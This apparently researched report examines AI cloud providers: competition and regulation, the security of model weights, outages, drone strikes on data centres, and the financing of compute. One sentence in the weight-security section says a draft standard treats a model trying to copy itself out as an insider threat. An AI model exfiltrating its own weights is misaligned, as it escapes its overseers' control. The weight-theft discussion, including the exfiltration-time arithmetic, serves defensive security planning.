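The best-documented complaint concerns Microsoft's software licences. The CMA found that Amazon and Google pay far more at wholesale for some of Microsoft's main business software than Azure's own customers pay for it. If a database licence costs £30 on Azure and £50 on Amazon's cloud, Amazon must charge £20 less for the machine to match Azure's total price, so it may lose the customer even if its machine is better or cheaper.

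This evidence concerns products such as databases and server software, but Microsoft could use its position in office software in a similar way to promote its AI assistant, Copilot. More than a million British organisations use Microsoft's business software, with about 20 million monthly users, and many now find Copilot in programs they already have. The CMA is examining whether rival AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

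The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a similar argument about Google in 2025. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, so it can reach millions of people who never chose an AI model. Microsoft rejects the CMA's provisional view and says all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" (Dhar, 2026, *UK watchdog proposes tougher scrutiny of Microsoft software*).

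Selling models through cloud accounts can also help outside labs. The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud partners rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and is now nearly half. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the partners' sales networks reach customers it would struggle to reach alone. In this case, the cloud companies have used their position to sell a rival's product for a fee. A new lab that isn't on these platforms would find it harder to reach the same customers.

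### When the supplier is also a rival

All three companies develop models that compete with those they host:

| Company | Own models | Outside labs' products it sells | Known stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Claude | At least 6.6% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Models from its Microsoft AI division | OpenAI's models, Claude | About 27% of OpenAI |
| Amazon | Nova | Claude, OpenAI's Frontier platform | About 9% of Anthropic; investment in OpenAI |

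Google is the most serious competitor of the three because Gemini is a frontier model and Google makes its own chips. Microsoft has long relied on OpenAI, but in 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run a division that develops its own AI products. AI Now described Amazon's work on its own models in 2025 as an initial effort.

Anthropic warned investors that the cloud providers could favour their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. A provider could, for example, list its own model first or connect it more smoothly to a customer's data. The provider keeps only a fee from each dollar a customer spends on Claude but keeps the whole dollar if the customer spends it on the provider's own model, though it also has to pay to develop and run that model.

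The warning is weak evidence that any of this has happened, because companies routinely list risks in a prospectus that may never occur. But it does show that Anthropic's lawyers think the risk is real enough to disclose.

The providers' investments make their motives harder to judge. Google has put about $23 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more. If Claude does well, Google gains through its shares, fees and chips, so it has less reason to harm Anthropic. Google may also have less reason to compete hard against Anthropic, which could be bad for customers. Anthropic's agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99%, but Hindustan Times reports that Google can waive this cap and Amazon can waive its own.

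### What a provider learns from a customer

A lab's orders show its cloud provider how much compute the lab expects to need and when, which may reveal when it plans to train or release a model. A provider that bills Anthropic's customers also knows who buys Claude and how much they spend. At the end of 2025, third parties such as the cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, according to Business Standard. Anthropic warned that what providers know about its prices and terms could affect how much compute they give it and how hard they promote its products.

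Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether providers have used such information against a lab. For example, if Google offered a discount to one of Anthropic's largest customers, it might have learned of the customer from billing records or from its own sales staff. Using several clouds gives a lab some protection, because each provider sees only part of the lab's business.

### What regulators have found

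Britain has gone furthest in public. Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the cloud market and passed the case to the CMA in October 2023. In provisional findings published in January 2025, the CMA illustrated what weak competition might cost. UK customers spent £9 billion on cloud services in 2023, and if prices were 5% above a competitive level, the yearly overcharge would be

£9 billion × 0.05 ÷ 1.05 ≈ £430 million.

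Engadget's *UK seeks greater regulatory power over Microsoft and Amazon Web Services* reports the same 5% figure, which was an example rather than a measured overcharge. The CMA also acknowledged that clouds are so expensive to build that a market may have room for only a few effective competitors.

In its final decision in July 2025, the inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA set binding rules for their conduct. In March 2026, the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes, which Kirkwood points out departed from the inquiry's recommendation.

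The voluntary changes did little about Microsoft's licences, so the CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May. In October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for that software, including Copilot. The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) reports that the CMA doubted AI would erode Microsoft's power within five years. Consultation on the proposal has closed, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). A designation would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law. The CMA may still open a full investigation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and plans to report on their progress in spring 2027.

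In November 2025, the European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on large platforms designated as "gatekeepers". Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's usual size thresholds. The third examines whether the law, written largely with consumer platforms in mind, can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. The Commission aimed to finish the first two within about a year and the third within about 18 months.

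The US FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft under the Biden administration. Kirkwood reports that it covers Microsoft's licensing terms, including whether they lock customers into its cloud. The investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and outsiders can't judge how strong the case is because the FTC generally keeps such investigations confidential.

The British findings are strong evidence that ordinary businesses have trouble leaving Amazon and Microsoft, but much weaker evidence that frontier labs do, because labs negotiate their own contracts and can hire engineers to move their software.

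### The critics' larger argument

Some critics think the whole industry depends on the same few companies, and that looking for individual abuses misses this. AI Now argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain whichever way AI develops. They control the supply if compute stays scarce, and can sell AI to more people if models become cheaper to run. Even CoreWeave, a competitor, depended heavily on Microsoft as a customer when it went public in 2025.

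This argument is persuasive about the companies' advantages, but it overstates how certain their success is. Cheaper models help a cloud company only if customers buy enough of them to keep its data centres busy, because the company has to pay for the data centres even when they are unused.

To understand how this dependence arises, Luitse studied archived product pages, company blog posts and press releases from January 2017 to April 2021. She identified three sources of power. The cloud companies combine chips, development tools and finished AI services in one system. They encourage other businesses to build products on it. They also offer simple services that hide the underlying technology, so customers can use AI without understanding or controlling how it works. Each practice makes the system more useful and harder to leave.

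The study explains how lock-in can grow without an explicit ban on switching. However, its evidence ends before ChatGPT's release, and companies' publicity can't show their contract terms or whether customers would have chosen differently. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari use the term "Big AI" for the similar idea that AI development and the infrastructure of big technology companies now depend on each other.

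### More concentration and more rivalry

The strongest evidence against the critics is how quickly OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft weakened. OpenAI had a $38 billion contract with Amazon and agreed in February 2026 to expand it by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% that day, while shares in Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly. Investors apparently thought the exclusivity had some value, and Microsoft gave it up without a regulator's order.

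Competition among models is intense too, and the cloud companies evidently haven't stopped rivals from cutting prices. According to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the open models mostly won cheap or high-volume work.

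New providers have also won large customers. Anthropic, for example, has contracts for compute outside the hyperscalers with Nscale, Lambda and SpaceX. Rapid market growth makes entry easier because newcomers can compete for new work without persuading customers to abandon existing systems. The CMA found that UK cloud spending was growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, spending added in the past year makes up about 23% of the total (0.3 ÷ 1.3). But much of that added spending comes from existing customers, who may find it easiest to stay with their current provider.

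The hyperscalers can own a rising share of the world's AI compute while competing harder with one another. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and a low number for a market of many small firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about 10%. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split their combined 36% equally, the calculation is

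25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157.

Counting smaller owners, AI compute scores roughly 1,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of each owner's percentage share. The British cloud market is more concentrated, scoring between about 1,800 and 3,300, with Amazon and Microsoft holding 30 to 40% each and Google 5 to 10%. If a single company owned the hyperscalers' 71% of AI compute, the score would be above 5,000.

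However, chip ownership is only a rough guide to how much compute a lab can rent, because owners keep many of their chips for themselves and have already rented out much of the rest on long contracts. The market for a new gigawatt of compute may therefore be more concentrated than chip ownership.

A lab that wants a gigawatt of computing capacity can still seek offers from several cloud companies that badly want its business. OpenAI and Anthropic have used that rivalry to get investment and better terms. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips, runs its software on one kind of hardware and can't promise billions of dollars has much less bargaining power. If cloud companies hold too much power over AI, small developers are probably the first to feel it, but there is very little public evidence about how providers treat them.

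## What if a provider is breached, fails or is attacked?

A few companies run much of the world's computing, so a single failure or attack at one of them can affect a very large number of customers. A thief could copy a lab's model, a software fault could cut off the lab's users, and a war could destroy data centers. Large cloud companies have already had a serious break-in, a serious outage and a military strike, but there is no publicly known case of someone stealing a frontier lab's weights from one.

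### Where the weights are and who can reach them

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that the thief needs only enough compute to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. The lab can't monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. The report counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French lab Mistral, and neither leak is known to have involved a break-in at a cloud provider.

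During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves a copy so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. Once the model is in service, each group of machines that answers requests holds a full copy. Researchers also need access, and *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that some weights still sit on researchers' own machines and laptops, though labs increasingly keep them inside data centres.

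On a rented cluster, the cloud provider guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps customers' systems separate. The lab decides which of its staff and programs may use the model's weights. On a platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider also runs the model, so it has to protect a copy of the weights on machines that the lab doesn't control. A thief could steal the weights through either company, for example by bribing a lab employee or tampering with the provider's equipment, so strong security at one doesn't make up for a weakly guarded copy at the other.

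Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. "Confidential computing" keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, identifies remaining gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs generally don't promise to withstand a physical attack.

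A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection carries *B* bits per second, copying them out takes

*t* = 8*W* ÷ *B* seconds.

A thief would need about six hours to copy a 2,800-gigabyte model such as Kimi K3 at a billion bits per second, and 259 days at a million. The slower connection could still carry around 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a research team. A public service is harder to limit because it sends out much more text. If 1.2 million copies of the model each wrote 50 tokens a second, their answers alone would need nearly two billion bits per second, and a connection that fast could carry the weights out in a little over three hours. Separate limits on each group of machines would help against a thief who controlled only one group. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about bandwidth limits,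 and these figures suggest that both sides may be right about different kinds of machine.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

### How secure are the labs?

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should stop.

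| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
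| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but much less on the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful as a common vocabulary than as a prediction of which attacks would fail.

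Labs don't publicly state which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*. Anthropic comes closest, but it uses its own scale. In May 2025, it switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include limits on outgoing data and are aimed at roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, not at determined states. In 2026, it decided to delay a training run, partly to protect the weights, which suggests that it didn't consider its defences good enough for the next model.

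Nobody seems close to SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The task force behind the Thiergart draft wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, which shows interest but doesn't commit either company. The draft assumes attackers comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, which many of the same defences would hinder.

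In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. He led the RAND study, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its importance, but some of the work does have to begin years ahead. A lab can't add new security features to a chip once it is built, or easily turn an ordinary data centre into a facility fit for state secrets.

Attackers could steal training methods even if the model weights were perfectly protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a valuable method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

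### The break-in at Microsoft

The best-documented security failure at a large cloud company was the breach of Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. Hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was an American panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

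The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. Combined with another flaw, it gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

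The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also failed to notice the theft on its own and took months to correct a public statement about its cause. Joyce (2024), who served on the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security, but he wrote only weeks after the review, too early to judge the results.

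The case is relevant to AI labs even though no model weights are known to have been involved and a lab can put extra protection around its weights that an email account doesn't have. A customer's own precautions could do little against someone who held the provider's key, but they could help the customer notice the break-in. The State Department found it because it had paid for detailed records of who opened its mail. The board recommended that providers include basic records of this kind at no extra charge, which would also help a lab that rents a cluster notice an intrusion.

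### Fifteen hours in October 2025

Amazon's worst recent software outage did not involve an attack. It began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, AWS's largest region, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing error. DynamoDB is a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Other programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One program writes updated lists of DynamoDB's addresses, and three copies of a second program put the lists into use. On the night of the outage, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed an even newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the other copy deleted. This left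 DynamoDB's entry for the region empty, and the software couldn't repair it.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | Programs can no longer make new connections to DynamoDB |
| 12:38 am | Engineers find the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, but customers can't start new virtual machines |
| 5:28 am | New machines begin to start again, many without a working network connection |
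| 9:36 am | Engineers stop an automatic system from removing healthy machines from service |
| 10:36 am | Network settings catch up |
| 1:50 pm | Virtual machines start normally again |
| 2:20 pm | The last of the main services recovers |

Most of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to contact each of them every few minutes, and it needs the DynamoDB database to do so. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers had to register again at once that their requests expired and rejoined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Once new machines started, a backlog of network settings made some of them look faulty. Automatic checks kept removing them and putting them back, which also took healthy capacity out of service.

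Customers also lost services for running code on demand, managing containers (packaged software) and answering calls. Some callers heard only busy tones or silence. A few data warehouses stayed down until the next morning. Some customers in other regions couldn't sign in because sign-in depended on the Virginia region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* lists Amazon's own shop, Signal and Snapchat among the services affected, and criticizes Amazon's account for not explaining why the repair took so long.

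Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so a training run in Virginia could have continued if it didn't rely on one of the failed services. But a chatbot that needed more machines to meet the morning's demand couldn't have got them there.

AWS promises a public summary after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers. As of July 2026, the latest summary covered the October 2025 outage, so Amazon had reported no comparable software failure since. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that Microsoft's cloud also had an outage in October 2025, which affected the websites of Costco, Starbucks and Alaska Airlines, and an email failure in January 2026 that affected thousands of users.

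### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed the damage on its status page. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

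AWS divides each region into at least three zones, separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). If one zone fails, the others take over its work. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

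Delivery companies, payment companies and several banks reported disruptions. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said the cause of the banks' problems was unclear. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* later linked some of those problems to AWS, citing a person familiar with the situation.

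On 15 September, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. The strikes disrupted far fewer people than the October outage, but they were much worse for customers without a backup.

AI clusters are more vulnerable than ordinary cloud services. If one building fails, another can take over the websites it hosts, but a lab rarely has a second, idle cluster large enough for a big training run. If a cluster were destroyed, a lab with copies of the weights elsewhere would keep the model but lose the chips and perhaps months of time. The size of AI clusters would help regulators find them, but it also makes them easier for an enemy to find.

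The UAE appears to be reconsidering whether to concentrate AI computing on one site. It had planned to build a 5 GW AI campus with American partners on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project will now probably be spread across sites around the country, and that officials are considering air defences and underground buildings. In April, Iran had published a video naming the campus's first phase as a possible target. That phase, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and others. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned, and NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that construction of the first phase is expected to continue.

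If the campus were split into five equal sites, destroying one would take out only a fifth of it. But each site would need its own guards, power and air defence, and training one model across several sites is harder. Such training also conflicts with the draft SL5 standard, which keeps each group of machines that holds the most sensitive weights inside a single facility and requires staff to carry large transfers between facilities on encrypted drives. These rules would make training across distant sites slow or perhaps impossible.

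A foreign site also raises the risk of theft, because the host government controls the territory. RAND warns that companies have a much harder time protecting model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power to carry out such thefts on their own soil. Clusters within a hostile country's striking range seem better suited to serving users than to training, since a lab can move users' requests to another site more easily than a half-finished training run. But serving users still requires a copy of the weights on site, where they could be stolen.

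### Fewer providers, or more?

A large provider can afford better security staff than a small one, and its customers get protections they might never have set up themselves. But each of its mistakes affects more people. Suppose a hundred small providers each serve 1% of customers and have a 4% chance of a serious breach each year. On average, breaches affect 4% of customers a year. If a single provider served everyone and had a 2% chance, the average would fall to 2%, but a breach could affect every customer at once.

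Concentration is worthwhile only if large providers are much more secure than smaller ones and society can cope with a rare failure. Microsoft's case shows that large providers don't always meet the first condition, though its competitors' controls suggest that they can. The second condition is more doubtful for banks and hospitals, which may have no alternative if they all lose service at once.

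A lab faces a similar choice when it spreads its work over several clouds. If each cloud is down for 14.5 hours a year, independently of the others, a lab that uses three will almost never lose all of them at once, but it will lose one of them for about 43 hours a year in total. The other two can take over only if they have spare machines, which labs seldom had in 2026, though a slower service is usually better than none.

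For theft, the arithmetic goes the other way. If each of *n* providers has an independent chance *q* of losing a copy of the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 2%, the chance of theft is 2% with one provider and 5.9% with three. These figures are invented, and a lab's own staff may be a bigger risk than any provider. But a thief needs only one copy, so good security at two providers doesn't help if the third is careless.

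Using several clouds therefore does more to keep a lab's service running than to protect its secrets. A lab can ease this tradeoff by keeping its newest and most dangerous model with one or two well-defended providers and running older or smaller models on the rest. Compute shortages make this difficult, because a lab that needs every available chip to serve its customers can't always choose where its newest model runs.

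## What if demand falls short of the spending?

While compute is scarce, cloud companies can rent out nearly everything they build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But companies have to order chips and start buildings a year or more before they know how much capacity customers will want, and they increasingly borrow to do so. If demand is lower than expected, their shareholders, lenders, suppliers or the labs that promised to use the machines could bear the loss.

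### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta expect to spend about $745 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, more than three times what they spent in 2024.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | about 220 | Calendar year; cash spending by the whole company |
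| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | Calendar year; cash spending |
| Microsoft | 56 | 88 | about 175 | Fiscal years to June for 2024 and 2025, with finance leases; basis for 2026 unclear |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | about 150 | Calendar year; includes repayments on finance leases |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' annual results, and the 2026 figures for Microsoft and Meta come from LaC News24 (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable. Microsoft counts finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like buying the asset on credit) when they begin, while Amazon's cash figure leaves them out. Amazon's total also includes spending on robots and satellites.

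Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' total spending could reach $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

Oracle is smaller but more stretched. It expects a net outlay of about $70 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, more than its revenue of $67.4 billion the year before, according to Aesop Academy (2026). It plans to raise about $40 billion of that from lenders and shareholders. Many of its AI customers pay for their chips in advance or bring their own, so Oracle would lose less if they left.

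### From cash to borrowed money

Hyperscalers pay for new data centres first with cash from their operations. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, $9.1 billion more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that the company raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it was borrowing well before it had to.

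Amazon's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft, by contrast, had $18.6 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter (ServerNews, *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*).

The five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that her company hadn't used the debt markets, so presumably the other four sold nearly all of them. Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027.

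Leasing lets a company use buildings and chips without paying for them upfront. The owner borrows the purchase price, and lenders agree because the tenant has promised years of rent. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The owners' ability to repay their loans therefore depends on whether Anthropic can pay its rent. One of its leases, for a 401 MW campus in Kentucky, runs for twenty years, compared with five for its chip leases.

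### Who loses if the lab stops paying?

On 26 October 2026, Broadcom announced a second deal, worth $63 billion, in which a separate company buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. The first deal was worth $35 billion.

The new company borrows from banks and from Blackstone, an investment firm. It uses the money to buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which is paid at the time of sale. Deliveries should begin in 2027. Anthropic rents the equipment, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders. About $43.5 billion of the financing, or 69%, is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Senior lenders are repaid first if there isn't enough money for everyone.

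If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the equipment. Broadcom has promised to cover the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If the debt is *D* and the equipment sells for *R*, Broadcom pays

max(0, 0.725*D* − *R*).

Suppose the company still owes $50 billion when the rent stops, and recovers nothing further from Anthropic:

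| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $16.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| Nothing | $36.25 billion | $13.75 billion |

If senior debt is still 69% of the total, the senior lenders are owed $34.5 billion and get all of it back in each case. The junior lenders, including Blackstone, take the first losses. Once the equipment is worth less than 72.5% of the debt, Broadcom bears any further losses.

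The equipment might well sell for very little. If Anthropic stopped paying, it would most likely be in a slump, when other labs were also trying to get rid of compute. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder to rent out again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers use them.

Broadcom may also lend Anthropic some of the rent. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover some lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest is 9% and compounds instead of being due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.54 billion with annual compounding. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, and at that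 rate for all five years it would owe $1.84 billion. Rent that Anthropic pays with notes still reduces the leasing company's debt, so Broadcom's guarantee shrinks as its loan to Anthropic grows. Adding the two maximums would therefore overstate Broadcom's exposure.

ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the banks grew uneasy in the last weeks of the talks, and that Broadcom's chief executive won them over with higher interest and further assurances. Moody's, another rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that several such deals in a short time would increase its risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that guarantees from suppliers may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

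### Circular financing

Circular financing, in which a supplier gets its investment or loan back as sales, can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the provider's machines. The provider gets back only the cash it paid out, but it reports $10 billion of extra revenue and owns shares in the lab. If it used that revenue growth to justify building more data centres, it would be relying on demand that it had funded itself.

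The provider can also report a gain when the lab's valuation rises. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion increase in the value of its private investments, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such gains can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in the third quarter, partly because SpaceX's shares fell.

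The sales are real, since the lab uses the machines, but the lab eventually needs customers to pay enough to replace the investors' money. OpenAI was far from that point in 2025. According to leaked accounts, it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and about half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, more than OpenAI earned from all its customers. Anthropic, as the contracts showed, has paid for most of its compute from its own revenue.

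Supplier financing is also likely to become scarcer or more expensive when a lab most needs it. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and Broadcom's higher interest rate applies when revenue falls short. Suppliers have good reason to protect themselves this way, but doing so would deepen a slump.

### How much of the backlog depends on two labs

Cloud companies defend their spending by pointing to their backlogs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had nearly $1.7 trillion of signed but undelivered contracts before their October results, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil*. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026), estimates how much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic:

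| Provider | Backlog, autumn 2025 | Latest backlog, 2026 | Two labs' share of backlog | Two labs' share of second-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $200 billion | $578 billion | 45–50% | About 6% |
| Google Cloud | $155 billion | $514 billion (June) | 40% | About 45% |
| Microsoft | $392 billion | $677 billion | 30–40% | About 25% |

The 2025 figures are from S&P Global (2025). The revenue shares for Google and Microsoft refer to their main cloud platforms, while Microsoft's backlog covers all its business contracts.

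By these estimates, the two labs account for between $640 billion and $730 billion of the June backlogs, or about two-fifths of the total. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between the two labs and Amazon, which is 43% of Amazon's backlog.

Jefferies may have put Microsoft's share too low. Microsoft's backlog grew by about $310 billion over the year to June, to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Microsoft resells the frontier*. Even if OpenAI had no outstanding orders at the start of that year, other customers could account for at most

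($678 billion − $310 billion) × 1.25 = $460 billion.

That leaves at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. Any orders OpenAI already had would raise its share, which Tunguz and Foley both put at nearly half. Oracle is just as exposed, because OpenAI accounts for about $300 billion of its $638 billion backlog. The two labs together probably account for between two-fifths and half of all these companies' contracts, though Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, puts their share at more than half.

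A backlog doesn't show whether a customer will be able to pay. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but OpenAI hasn't published the cancellation terms for most of its contracts. If either lab ran out of money, a non-cancellable contract would mainly give the provider a better claim in bankruptcy court.

### When revenue grows half as fast as planned

A lab's compute bills are fixed for years, but most of its customers pay only for what they use. By June 2026, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

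Take an imaginary lab with $60 billion of revenue this year, which expects to double its revenue in each of the next two. It has signed compute contracts worth 60% of its planned revenue, or $72 billion next year and $144 billion the year after, and must pay them in full. Sales partners and marketing take 20% of revenue. Staff and everything else cost $15 billion a year. With revenue *R* and a compute bill *C*, the cash left in a year, in billions of dollars, is

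0.8*R* − *C* − 15.

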